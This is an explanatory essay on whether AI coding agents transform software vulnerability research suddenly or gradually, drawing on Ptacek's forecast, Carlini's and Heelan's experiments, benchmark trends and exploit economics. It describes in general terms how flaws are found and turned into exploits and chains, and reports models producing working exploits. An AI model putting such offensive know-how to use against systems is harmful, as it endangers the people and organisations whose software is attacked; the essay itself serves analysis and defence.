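# Whether coding agents bring a step change or gradual improvement to vulnerability research

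## Vulnerability research, coding agents and what would count as a step change

In his March 2026 essay *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, the security researcher Thomas Ptacek predicted that AI coding agents would transform the search for exploitable software flaws within a few months. He expected the change to be a "step function" rather than a "slow burn".

Vulnerability research is the search for vulnerabilities, which are mistakes in software that let someone break a security rule, for example by reading another person's data or running code on a machine they do not control. Some researchers report what they find to the software's maker for repair, and others sell it to governments or use it to break into systems. Ptacek did this work professionally for fifteen years. jericho.blog's *Vulnerability Research Isn’t Cooked; It’s Burned Beyond Recognition* (2026), a reply posted a week after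 his essay, agreed with him and mainly criticized what he had left out. It is harder to settle whether coding agents bring a sudden change or continue progress that was already fast.

### From flaw to patch

A hypothetical photo-printing company lets customers upload pictures through its website, and a program on its server shrinks each one to a thumbnail. Every picture file contains the picture's width and height, which the program uses to calculate how much memory to set aside. For one rare file format, the programmer got this calculation wrong. Given certain dimensions, the program sets aside too little memory and writes past the end of it, overwriting whatever is stored next.

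Discovery happens when someone reading or testing the code notices the bad sum. At that point the vulnerability is only suspected, because an attacker may have no way to reach the flaw. If the website rejects that rare format before the thumbnail program opens the file, the company has a bug but no vulnerability. If the website passes a stranger's upload to the program, the flaw is reachable, and the researcher can try to build an exploit, which is an input or program that uses the vulnerability to get a forbidden result. A first attempt, called a proof of concept, might only crash the thumbnail program. A finished exploit would reliably make the server run the attacker's own instructions.

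A researcher who wants the hole closed sends a report to the program's maker, perhaps with the crashing picture as evidence. Somebody there has to triage the report, which means checking it, judging how severe the hole is and deciding what to do. A programmer then writes a patch, and everyone who runs the program has to install it.

Attackers do not wait for that last step. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* reports that analysts at Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, put the average gap between a patch and the first attack at 32 days in 2021 and 2022 and at five days in 2023. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) puts it at minus seven days, because so many attacks now begin before a patch exists. The drop from 32 days to five came well before the agents Ptacek was writing about, so the length of the gap is poor evidence about them unless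 one accounts for the earlier trend.

### Finding a flaw and exploiting it are different jobs

Much of the dispute comes from treating discovery and exploit development as one task. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation study, Ablon and Bogart (2017) examined more than 200 exploits from a private research group, spanning 2002 to 2016. For about 14 percent of the entries, the group had a proof of concept but never built the full exploit. One flaw it found would run any program stored in a certain place on the target machine, but this had no effect until other flaws allowed the group to put a program there. The public catalogue understated another flaw, listing it as a way to crash a system while the group was privately using it to gain higher privileges.

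Which job is harder depends on the target. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that an exploit for a simple flaw in a web application often takes a few lines of code, and that the same approach carries over easily to similar flaws. Exploiting a flaw in how a program handles memory can be harder. The developer may have to arrange the program's memory in advance and get past defences that appear nowhere in the faulty code, because they act only when the program runs. The effort is greatest on hardened targets, which are protected by several layers of defence, such as modern browsers and operating system kernels. *Crash (exploit) and burn*, a report for the Atlantic Council (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025), found that one exploit often achieves nothing on a modern enterprise system, and that developers have to link several into a chain.

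"AI found hundreds of vulnerabilities" and "AI can break into a browser" are separate claims, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the other. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence on Anthropic's model Mythos Preview, found a clear jump in exploit development but found it unclear whether there was one in discovery. Exploit development does help with discovery, though. A working exploit proves that a flaw is real, so a model that is good at writing exploits can weed out its own false positives.

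### Zero-days, n-days and CVEs

A zero-day can mean a vulnerability unknown to the software's maker or one that attackers exploit before a fix exists, and the two meanings give very different counts. Ablon and Bogart use the term broadly, for any vulnerability without a public patch. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), Google's yearly tally, counts only those that attackers used before a patch was available, and reports 90 for 2025. If a friendly researcher reports the thumbnail flaw and the maker fixes it before anyone attacks, it was a zero-day in the broad sense but will never appear in Google's figures. Ptacek uses the broad sense when he predicts that people will simply ask agents for zero-days.

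An n-day is a vulnerability that has already been disclosed or patched but is still open on machines that nobody has updated. Mandiant analysed 138 exploited vulnerabilities disclosed in 2023 and found that attackers first exploited 97 as zero-days and 41 as n-days.

The usual unit for counting vulnerabilities is the CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of disclosed flaws. Authorised organisations each assign identifiers within their own area and publish the records. The catalogue is far from complete. Experts told Ablon and Bogart that the largest commercial database held perhaps 80 to 90 percent of publicly known vulnerabilities, and the CVE list about half of what that database held. On those guesses, CVEs covered about 40 to 45 percent of publicly known vulnerabilities in 2017. A rise in CVEs can therefore mean that people are finding more flaws or registering more of those they find.

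Most entries belong to an existing bug class, a documented family of flaws with a common cause, such as using memory after a program has freed it. CSET notes that researchers seldom discover a new class and spend much of their time looking for new instances of old ones, a task where it helps to match patterns across a lot of code.

### Fuzzers, oracles and agents

Vulnerability researchers used automation long before language models. Fuzzing, for example, means testing a program with huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) dates the word to 1990, when Miller and colleagues described a program that fed streams of random characters to other programs. It also reports that Adobe, Cisco, Google and Microsoft later made fuzzing part of their development process. A fuzzer testing the thumbnail program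 would feed it millions of corrupted pictures, and would trigger the bad sum if one happened to use the rare format with the right dimensions.

The fuzzer needs an oracle, an automatic test of whether a suspected vulnerability is real. The crudest oracle is a crash. *SoK* (2024), a review of how researchers evaluate fuzzers, lists subtler ones, including sanitizers, which are extra checks that flag a memory error even when the program keeps running. But every oracle tests for a particular rule. If the photo company's website let one customer look at another's pictures, nothing would crash, and no oracle would detect the flaw until somebody had written down who may see which pictures.

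A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and acts on the results in a loop. It could open the thumbnail program's source code, pick out the suspicious sum, write a picture file to test it, run the program on that file and draft a report on the result. It could also run a fuzzer along the way. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) singles out two properties of the underlying models that matter a good deal for bug hunting. Their outputs are partly random, so the same instruction can lead to different results on different runs. They also keep no memory from one run to the next. A second search of the same code therefore starts from scratch and could go differently, though it may find nothing new.

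Around the model sits the harness, the program that gives it tools, splits up the work and collects the results. *Harness Engineering* (2026) puts the relation as a sum: an agent is a model plus a harness, and the harness is everything except the model. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) adds that an update to the harness can fundamentally change how an agent behaves while the model stays the same. A better result from a new agent is thus not automatically a better model. (Fuzzing specialists also use "harness" for a small piece of code that connects a fuzzer to the software under test, which is a different thing.)

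### Who did the work before 2026

Ablon and Bogart sorted vulnerability researchers into tiers. Those in the top tier could write reliable exploits for difficult targets, and most of them sold to governments or defence contractors. Estimates of their number ran from 300 to 3,000. Researchers in the next tier could exploit easier targets, often with borrowed tools. Bug hunters, in the tier below, found flaws and perhaps sketched how an attack might work. Many of them worked for bounties, the rewards that companies pay for reports. Bugcrowd, a platform that runs bounty programmes, had more than 26,000 people signed up, but ten of them had collected 23 percent of the money.

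Eight years later, more hackers had joined bug bounty platforms, but the number of elite hackers had apparently not grown. DeSombre Bernsen reports that Bugcrowd had over 200,000 hackers. Yet the experts she interviewed thought that only thousands of people worldwide could find a zero-day and write an exploit for it, and that the number who could learn to do it well was in the low hundreds. Their estimates are insiders' guesses about a secretive trade, and the two studies defined skill differently. An analysis at War on the Rocks describes a similar shortage in China, whose large espionage apparatus relies on a relatively small pool of elite civilian hackers.

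The nature of the work kept the number of researchers small. DeSombre Bernsen describes it as highly manual, with a researcher reading through a target's code and the other code it depends on, looking for small oddities. The Linux kernel alone had over 27 million lines in 2024. An exploit for a widely used product could take six to eighteen months of full-time work, with no income until somebody bought it, and most researchers left the profession within a decade. Ablon and Bogart's median of 22 days is much shorter, but it covers only the time after the group had found an exploitable flaw, and their data end in 2016.

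The few vulnerability researchers worked on browsers and phones, where the rewards were, and left most other software alone. One sign of how little attention software received is that the exploits in the RAND data had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years, and outsiders found and disclosed only about 5.7 percent of the underlying vulnerabilities in a given year. The sample came from one skilled group, so it may lean towards flaws that were hard to find. DeSombre Bernsen's interviewees reported that by 2025 it had become more common for two researchers to find the same bug, as researchers crowded onto the products of a few big firms.

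### Three things "step change" can mean

Ptacek's forecast covers the improvement of models, the economics of exploit development, and the trouble he expects for hospitals and banks. Each of these claims needs a separate test.

One meaning of "step change" is a sudden jump in capability. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research group AI Impacts, defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above what one would expect from extrapolating the past. The size of the jump is the number of years that earlier progress would have needed to cover the same distance, though months are a better unit in a field that moves as quickly as AI. Very large jumps are rare. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) lists ten events worth more than a century of earlier progress, and 53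 smaller or less certain ones. AI Impacts acknowledges that the definition depends on a judgment about how to extrapolate past progress.

"Step change" can also mean a sharp drop in the cost per confirmed vulnerability, including the cost of the time people spend checking false reports. Suppose a report costs $50 to generate and $200 to check. Each confirmed vulnerability then costs $5,000 if one report in twenty is real, and about $280 if nine in ten are. An agent could bring about this eighteenfold drop without finding any flaw that its predecessor would have missed.

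A step change could also show up in counts of disclosures and attacks, as a break from an established range. The yearly number of zero-days that Google saw attackers exploit stayed between 60 and 100 for several years up to 2025, so 200 in a year would be strong evidence of a step change, while 95 would be little evidence. Google can count only the attacks that somebody detects.

Any of these can happen without the others. A company might train a model far above the trend and give only defenders access, so capability would jump without a rise in attacks. Spending can also raise the number of vulnerabilities found without any new capability. Epoch AI found a sharp rise in serious CVEs from 21 organisations in the spring of 2026, just as they got access to Mythos Preview, but Anthropic was also providing up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many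 of the same flaws with that much spending. Attacks also depend on whether attackers need new flaws, and a criminal who already gets in through n-days on unpatched machines gains little from a new zero-day.

Steep but steady growth can also be mistaken for a step change. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete on their own, measured by how long the same tasks take people. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate that this length doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate it grows almost sixfold in a year, so someone who tries the newest model once a year will see a leap each time, even though the growth rate hasn't changed.

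Gradual improvement can look more like a step change to someone watching a single threshold. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the firm Lyptus Research found that the length of the tasks models can complete has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and that the best models it tested succeeded half the time on tasks that take an expert about three hours. At that rate, models would do as well on twelve-hour tasks after two more doublings, in a little under a year. Someone who cares only about a twelve-hour task would see models fail at it repeatedly and then fairly suddenly succeed.

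The choice of trend line can by itself make steady progress look like a jump. In November 2025, three months before its 4.7-month figure, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months. A model exactly on the faster line after one year would have made more than twenty months of progress by the slower line, and so would appear over eight months ahead of schedule.

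## The case for a step change

Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, traces Ptacek's forecast partly to *AI Finds Vulns You Can't With Nicholas Carlini* (Security Cryptography Whatever, 2026), an episode of a podcast that Ptacek co-hosts. Carlini is a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He had used Claude Opus 4.6 to find 500 serious vulnerabilities, mostly in open-source code that fuzzers had been testing for years.

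### Five premises

*Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* is a lively essay and not a formal argument, but its reasoning comes down to five premises:

1. Models already have the knowledge. In training, a leading model absorbs a vast amount of source code, every documented bug class and the known ways of turning a memory error into control of a program. It also learns how large code bases fit together, such as which parts of the Linux kernel depend on which others.
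2. Finding vulnerabilities is a search of the kind that models do well. The searcher matches code against known bug classes, then works out whether an attacker's input can reach the flaw and make use of it. In the thumbnail program, the bad sum is the pattern, and the condition to satisfy is that the website lets the rare picture format through.
3. An exploit attempt succeeds or fails, and a simple test shows which.
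4. Agents do not get bored, and will go on searching for as long as somebody pays for it.
5. General methods that use a lot of computation beat expertise that people build in by hand.

Carlini gave similar reasons on the podcast. He said about 90 percent of vulnerability research is matching code against something researchers have seen before. He thought he would still beat the model on a self-contained 300-line piece of code, given equal time. But the model can read every file in the Linux kernel, which he cannot do, and it hardly matters if half its effort goes to drivers that the computer never loads.

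Ptacek's example is a decade-old flaw in Ruby on Rails, a popular framework for building websites. The flaw combined three obscure details of how the framework handled input. He argues that a model trained on the source code has already learned all three and needs only a prompt to find the flaw. That is plausible, but people have written about this flaw at length, so it is a poor test of whether a model could have found it before they did.

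The most careful treatment of the third premise is Heelan's *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, published two months before Ptacek's essay. Heelan, a security researcher, expects exploit development to become limited by how many tokens (the units of text that models process and companies charge for) a group can buy, rather than how many hackers it employs. This can happen to a task if an agent can search for solutions unaided and a fast, accurate test can check them without a person. Exploit development meets both conditions. In one of his experiments, the exploit had to make a program contact another program that it could not normally reach, so any contact proved success.

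Heelan also notes that an agent can test an exploit repeatedly offline but cannot practise on somebody else's live network, where one mistake may get it detected and removed. The third premise therefore covers building the exploit but not the rest of a break-in.

The five premises give reasons to expect agents to become good at this work, but not to expect the change within months. Earlier models also knew the bug classes and never got bored. Yet when the writer of jericho.blog asked ChatGPT a couple of years ago to find simple web flaws in a code repository, it made up every flaw it reported and some of the files that supposedly contained them. The suddenness has to come from models recently becoming reliable enough to follow a long search without losing track. Ptacek's evidence for this was mostly testimony. Carlini called Opus 4.5, the model before the one he used, the big "step function",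 and said that people had seen the same with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. He added that he did not really understand why the models improve.

### Software that nobody bothered to attack

The economic argument is probably less obvious than the technical one, but it has more effect on who gets hurt.

Ptacek recalls that by the 2000s, the best exploit developers he knew could explain in detail how font software arranges its memory. Font code handles data from strangers, and it gave them the control they needed to make browser exploits reliable. They put up with the tedious work because browsers were valuable targets. Hardly anyone would go to that trouble for a hospital's printer, so the printer was safe even if its code was terrible. Ptacek concludes that a "scarcity of elite attention" has protected much of the world's software, alongside its actual defences.

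Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, had already put a similar idea into a formula for criminals who want money:

value of an attack = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding the vulnerability and building the exploit

Suppose a criminal makes $1 from each victim. A program with 10 million users is worth attacking even if the exploit costs $2 million, because the profit is $8 million. A program with 10,000 users brings in only $10,000. Its exploit would be cheaper, since nobody has hardened the code, but at $50,000 the attack still loses $40,000. If an agent cuts that cost to $1,000, the attack makes $9,000. The same agent could add at most $2 million to the $8 million from the popular program, a gain of a quarter, whereas the obscure program goes from not worth attacking to worth attacking. (The figures are invented, but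 the paper makes the same point: a program with a thousandth of the users does not cost a thousandth as much to exploit.)

In Ptacek's version of the argument, elite developers ignore obscure targets even when attacking them would be profitable. Ransomware against a regional bank can pay well, but a reliable exploit for the Chrome browser pays better, and a developer can't spend the same six months on both. Agents remove that choice because anyone who can pay can run another hundred copies. He expects attackers to stop picking targets and "just aim at everything".

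Mediocre agents might be enough for a step change. Carlini and colleagues (2025) point out that if a tenth of attempts fail because the model imagined the flaw, the attacker loses only about a tenth of the value. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents can be effective attackers without being expert hackers, and that barely maintained components offer a way into more important systems. A steady fall in costs could then produce a fairly sudden wave of attacks if many targets sit just below the point where attacking them is profitable, but it would produce a gradual rise if the targets are spread out evenly.

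Fixing vulnerabilities does not get easier at the same rate as finding them. Chrome updates itself, but Ptacek writes that to patch some of the equipment in a bank or hospital, somebody has to drive there and push a button.

Two objections came up in the news site LWN's discussion of *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*. The first was that developers can run the same agents on their own code before releasing it. Another reader replied that many small projects won't, because they lack time or dislike the tools, and those are the projects that attackers used to ignore. The second came from LWN's editor, Jonathan Corbet, who doubted that agents would stay cheap because he expected AI companies to stop selling their models at a loss. A commenter estimated in reply that hardware for running a model would cost a light user about $50 a month. Even if prices rose several times over, running a model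 would cost a tiny fraction of an expert's salary, so the objection about subsidies seems weaker than the one about defenders.

### The bitter lesson

The fifth premise comes from *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay on 70 years of AI research. Sutton argues that researchers keep trying to build their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This is satisfying and helps at first, but progress then levels off, and a more general method that can use far more computation overtakes it. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. The same thing happened in speech recognition, computer vision and, twenty years after chess, Go.

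Ptacek thinks coding agents will transform security next. He had imagined agents equipped with fuzzers, code indexers and other specialist tools, but Carlini got his results by repeatedly asking Claude to look for a vulnerability, each time starting from a different file. Ptacek says researchers spend a fifth of their time on computer science and the rest on work he compares to enormous jigsaw puzzles, which anyone can now use agents to solve.

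jericho.blog doubted that it was this simple, and described the work as needing considerable time to train a model on particular bug classes. Carlini's account contradicts that. He used the model that Anthropic sold to everyone, with a prompt of perhaps 30 lines that did not explain any type of flaw. He also described a harness he started writing in November 2024, which let the model edit six files and run three commands, because with any more freedom it would break the machine. Newer models want to run one job in the background while they read code, and the old restrictions only get in their way.

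Another of his examples supports the lesson less clearly. On a science benchmark, Opus 4.5 scored about 40 percent with the benchmark designers' harness and about 92 percent when Carlini replaced it with Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent. The elaborate harness was limiting the model, as Sutton would predict. But the model was the same both times, so the choice of harness more than doubled the score. Carlini's preference for simple harnesses also suits his position, because his employer wants to know what the bare model can do and he does not pay for his tokens. He expected other companies to find uses for harnesses that do the job more cheaply.

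Sutton's history is also a weak argument for a *sudden* change. He says built-in knowledge always helps in the short term, and a forecast about the next few months is short-term. He also writes that general methods took over language processing gradually, over decades.

### What Ptacek predicted

Seven of the essay's predictions are specific enough to check, though it gives few dates. The right-hand column suggests what would count against each.

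| Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Agents drastically change exploit development "within the next few months" | By late 2026, skilled people still build most exploits by hand |
| A large share of high-impact research, "maybe even most of it", consists of pointing an agent at source code and asking for zero-days | Most serious findings still come from people or from elaborate specialist systems |
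| Maintainers get a steady feed of verified, serious vulnerabilities | Most reports are still false or trivial |
| Agents produce full chains of exploits against hardened targets "soon" | Agents find flaws in browsers and kernels but cannot get through all the layers |
| Attackers turn to neglected systems, such as routers and printers | Attacks stay concentrated on the products that attackers already favoured |
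| Keeping source code secret gives little protection | Agents find far fewer flaws without the source |
| Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have the same capabilities in nine months | A clear gap remains at the end of December 2026 |

The prediction about maintainers was already coming true. In the LWN discussion, the kernel developer Willy Tarreau wrote that the Linux security list had received two or three reports a week about two years earlier, then perhaps ten a week. AI-written rubbish accounted for that increase. Since the start of 2026 the list had received five to ten reports a *day*, and most were correct. Different people had also begun to report the same bug, which he said had never happened before. He suspected that reporters were clearing a backlog of old bugs, in which case the number of reports would eventually fall.

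The open-weight prediction was also modest. One LWN commenter, going from memory, put Chinese models about six months behind American ones, down from twelve a year earlier. Heelan had made a stronger claim than Ptacek about neglected devices. He was almost certain that an agent built on Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 could produce working exploits for a huge number of routers and cameras in under a week of work.

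Ptacek's riskiest prediction was that agents would build full exploit chains. Carlini had just told him that Opus 4.6 was "not yet excellent" at exploits, having managed perhaps two in 500 attempts on a Firefox flaw, so the prediction depended on models Ptacek had not seen. He reasoned that, for an agent, a browser's four layers of defence are the same problem repeated four times.

### Doubts from his colleagues

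Ptacek spent a week trying out the argument on veteran researchers. None disagreed about the direction, but several thought he had made it sound too easy.

A friend at a large software company expected layered defences to keep exploits difficult even once agents made flaws easy to find. Ptacek's only answer is his claim about repeated problems, and evidence from a week later partly supports each side. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's next model and distinguished defences that make an attack tedious from those that block it outright. They expected the tedious kind to become much weaker, since an agent can work through tedious steps quickly. Their model did link several flaws together to take full control of Linux from an ordinary account on the same machine. But after several thousand scans it had not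 turned any of its Linux kernel flaws into a working attack from another machine, which they put down to the kernel's layered defences. A few weeks earlier, according to *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years*, Carlini had told a conference that he had "a bunch" of remotely exploitable flaws in the kernel, having never found one before. They may not be the same flaws, but calling a flaw exploitable clearly did not yet mean that someone had built a working attack with it.

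The layers are irrelevant for a lot of software. jericho.blog notes that they do nothing against SQL injection, in which an attacker sends commands to a website's database through the site's ordinary inputs. Carlini's agent found such a flaw in Ghost, a popular publishing system, that let a stranger take over the administrator's account.

The same friend thought the field would still be led by people who could combine agents with formal methods and program analysis, which are ways of reasoning about code mathematically or with specialist software. Ptacek said he would be happy to be a little wrong about this, because those tools are the fun part. Max Planck Society's *AI agents and cybersecurity* supports the friend's view, arguing that the choice of model matters less than the tools it can use. If the friend is right, Ptacek's picture of someone simply typing "find me zero days" would be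 wrong, but his forecast about how many flaws people find would be much less affected.

The doubt Ptacek took most seriously came from the smartest vulnerability researcher he knows, who agreed that agents would produce working zero-days in nearly everything but considered that settled science, variations on what people have already written up. Many techniques have never been written down, and agents may not be able to reinvent them. Ptacek conceded that this leaves room for people at the very top of the field, but replied that most exploit development is not new science and that, in his own fifteen years, the findings with the most impact tended to be the boring ones. Heelan's experiments fit both views. His agents found no new general way around any defence and used gaps that human developers already use, but one agent combined them in a way Heelan had not seen before.

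Ptacek was less willing to concede on politics. A friend in policy work expected that the law would not restrict security research, but Ptacek thought new rules on AI-driven research were more likely than not. He feared that they would burden defenders while attackers used unregulated open-weight models.

### Who else expects a step change

Ptacek seems to have little to gain from being right. His biography describes him as a developer at Fly.io, a hosting company, and a founder of two security firms, so he is forecasting the decline of a trade he used to practise. But much of his evidence came from Carlini, a former colleague whose employer sells the model in question. An LWN reader complained that this was hardly the best way to get objective data.

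Anthropic's own researchers went further on 7 April, when they called Mythos Preview a "watershed moment for security". Carlini and colleagues reported that nobody had trained it specifically for this work, and that its abilities came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If so, other companies' models should gain similar abilities as they improve in the same ways. Carlini and colleagues also reported flaws in closed-source browsers and operating systems, which the model found after reconstructing approximate source code from the compiled programs. This supports Ptacek on closed source, but outsiders could not check the findings at the time, because the makers had yet to patch any of those flaws. Anthropic published cryptographic fingerprints of some of the reports so that it could later show it had not made the findings up.

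In May, *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) called Claude Mythos Preview's exploit development "a step-change over previous frontier models". Anthropic benefits when people think its models are powerful, though it also gave up sales by restricting this one. AISI, which has no model to sell, used milder words in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, calling the model "a step up" in a field where performance was already improving rapidly.

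Mathias Payer, an academic security researcher with no model to promote, reached a similar view. In *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal*, from April 2026, he describes an "immense jump" in exploitation over the previous three or four months and gives a cause that Ptacek's premises don't include. In 2025, people mostly asked a chatbot to read a file and report bugs, and the results were mostly rubbish. Agents can act on the result of each test, so they can develop a crude crash into a full exploit step by step. Payer expects this to make exploits a cheap commodity and to favour attackers for now. He is interested in automating defence, so the problem is good news for his research field. He also draws on Carlini's conference talk, so his agreement is not fully independent evidence.

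Others had announced the turning point well before Ptacek. Adkins, Evron and Schneier wrote in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (October 2025) that hacking agents were "going to change everything" and already rivalled and sometimes surpassed elite human hackers. Carlini dated the leap to the release of Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Payer to the first months of 2026, and Anthropic to Mythos Preview in April 2026. It is hard to say which of these was the step change, since they all fall within about half a year.

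## The case for gradual improvement

People doubt the step change for different reasons. Some argue that capability has not jumped, because models have improved steadily since 2024 and the newest ones continue that trend. Others accept that it has jumped but expect limited damage, either because software makers coped with fuzzers, an earlier tool for finding bugs automatically, or because the real shortage is of people to fix flaws. Some developers who use the models report that the models find only familiar kinds of flaws. Several well-known critics of AI companies mainly attack the evidence, most of which came from companies that sell models.

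### Two years of increments

Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, put the argument from continuity to a general audience shortly after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Newport, a computer scientist, had met people who thought that the ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities had appeared in this model out of nowhere. He replied that researchers had worried about it since the first consumer chatbots. In a 2024 experiment, GPT-4 exploited 87 percent of the known vulnerabilities that researchers gave it, while GPT-3.5 managed almost none. (A leap from nearly nothing to 87 percent between two models is an odd example of gradual progress.)

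The rest of the record looks more like gradual improvement. In August 2024, DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced the semifinal results of its AI Cyber Challenge, in which automated systems look for flaws that the organisers have planted in real software (DARPA, 2024). The systems found 22 planted flaws and patched 15 of them. They also found one genuine bug, in the database engine SQLite.

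That bug led a team at Google to try its own agent, Big Sleep, on the same program. The team showed the agent recent changes to SQLite's code and asked it to look for related, unfixed problems (Google Project Zero, 2024). In the successful run, the agent's first test failed because it relied on a missing component. The agent switched to another component and eventually crashed the program through a memory flaw, which SQLite's developers fixed the same day, before it reached an official release. The team then ran a fuzzer for 150 hours of processor time without finding the flaw. They believed Big Sleep's discovery was the first public case of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory flaw in widely used software, but they thought a fuzzer built for the target would probably do at least as well.

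A few weeks later, the security writer Bruce Schneier wrote in *AIs Discovering Vulnerabilities* (2024) that AIs "aren't very good at it yet, but they're getting better".

In May 2025 Heelan used OpenAI's o3 to find an unknown flaw in the Linux kernel, though with about fifty times as much noise as signal. The next month, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley published *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a test built from 1,507 known vulnerabilities in 188 projects. In the main task, an agent reads a description of a flaw and has to write an input that crashes the old version of the program but not the repaired one. The best combinations of agent and model succeeded about 20 percent of the time. The agents also found 17 new bugs, 15 of them zero-days, but only about 2 percent of the flaws overall, according to NYU's *AI agents are getting better at writing code*.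 Wang and colleagues later raised the number of zero-days to 34.

According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems in the competition's August 2025 final found 54 of 63 planted flaws, or 86 percent, up from 37 percent at the semifinal. They patched 43 and also found 18 real vulnerabilities, at an average cost of about $152 per task. The two rounds used different flaws, and the teams had a year to rebuild their systems, so the rise came partly from better models and partly from better engineering.

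By late 2025 several companies were routinely using agents for vulnerability research. Irregular's *The Rise of Autonomous Vulnerability Research Capabilities in LLMs* reports that OpenAI's agent Aardvark had been credited with ten CVEs and that Google DeepMind's CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes in six months. Big Sleep's total had risen from one vulnerability to more than 70 in about a year. Irregular, which tests models for AI companies, had found three zero-days while expanding its tests, without setting out to look for any.

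In January 2026 the OpenSSL project, whose code encrypts much of the internet's traffic, fixed twelve vulnerabilities that the security company AISLE had found with its AI system. Anthropic followed in February with 500 flaws it had found using Claude Opus 4.6, some of them in libraries such as Ghostscript (The Hacker News, 2026). *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (Axios, 2026) adds that the model had debuggers and fuzzers but no special instructions, and that a person validated every flaw. The same model then found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, according to *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025.

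DARPA called its final a "pivotal inflection point", and six months later Axios called the 500 flaws an "inflection point". A gradualist can fairly say that turning points this close together amount to gradual improvement.

These results are out of date and fall far below what agents could do by late 2026. In August, the security vendor TrendAI (2026) listed three systems above 90 percent on CyberGym, where 20 percent had been a good score.

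### Where the slope gets steeper

Newport's main evidence that Mythos Preview was just the next increment is its CyberGym score of 83.1 percent, up from 66.6 percent for Opus 4.6, which he calls solid incremental progress. Earlier scores support his view, since they had already risen by more than 40 points between the middle of 2025 and Opus 4.6. But scores can't exceed 100 percent, so the test can't show a large jump near the top. Mythos Preview failed about half as many tasks as Opus 4.6 (16.9 percent against 33.4), and in August its successor, Mythos 5, scored only 0.7 points higher, probably because of the test's limits.

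A more serious problem is that CyberGym tests only whether a model can cause a crash, whereas the biggest change in Mythos Preview was in its ability to write exploits. Ben Asher and colleagues spent about $4,000 on attempts to get Opus 4.6 to exploit Firefox. The two exploits it produced worked only in a test version of the browser without its sandbox, the layer that limits what a hijacked browser can do to the rest of the computer. In March they took this as a sign that defenders still had the advantage, but warned that the gap between finding bugs and exploiting them was unlikely to last very long. The gap closed a month later, when Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview and the model produced 181 working exploits.

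A change from two to 181 is hard to describe as one more increment. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, had tried earlier models on its own code. It ran Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its repositories and called the result "not just a refinement of what came before". The argument for gradual improvement has held up much better for finding flaws than for exploiting them, as Epoch AI's review also suggests, and Newport wrote mostly about finding them.

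Even if AI capabilities had improved perfectly smoothly, the effects on hospitals and banks would still be uncertain. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on global problems, responds to critics who showed that Mythos sat on existing trend lines. He argues that steady progress can still bring huge jumps in practical impact. His example is the number of security fixes in Firefox, which rose from 25 in January 2026 to 423 in April.

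### What happened with fuzzing

People who argue from precedent accept that a new tool can suddenly make it much easier to find flaws, but they deny that this has to end badly.

In June 2014, Esage wrote in *Fuzzing everything in 2014 for 0-day vulnerability disclosure* that fuzzing was already the most common way to hunt for bugs. She considered it well developed and well documented, but said that simply running some fuzzers was not enough to find valuable zero-days. Around the same time, Michal Zalewski was developing the fuzzer American Fuzzy Lop (AFL). It recorded which parts of a program each input reached, kept the inputs that reached new parts, and made further variations on those. The Big Sleep team later called AFL's effect a "dramatic step-change" and their own results minor by comparison. So vulnerability research has had at least one step change before, in a technique that an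 expert had just described as well developed.

Carlini and colleagues recall that when people first ran fuzzers on a large scale, others feared that attackers would find vulnerabilities faster, and attackers did. But defenders could run fuzzers too, and they had the advantage that they could fix what they found. In 2016 Google launched OSS-Fuzz, a service that continuously fuzzes important open-source projects and reports the results to their developers. Wang and colleagues report that it has found more than 13,000 vulnerabilities in over 1,000 projects.

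Fuzzers also ran out of easy bugs to find. AFL was very productive on SQLite in 2015, but by 2024 the Big Sleep team thought it had reached "a natural saturation point" there. Payer (2019) listed other limits in *The Fuzzing Hype-Train*. A fuzzer produces thousands of crashes, which somebody has to sort into separate bugs. It also hits what he called a coverage wall, because random inputs almost never get past a password check or a checksum (a number stored in a file to show that its contents are intact).

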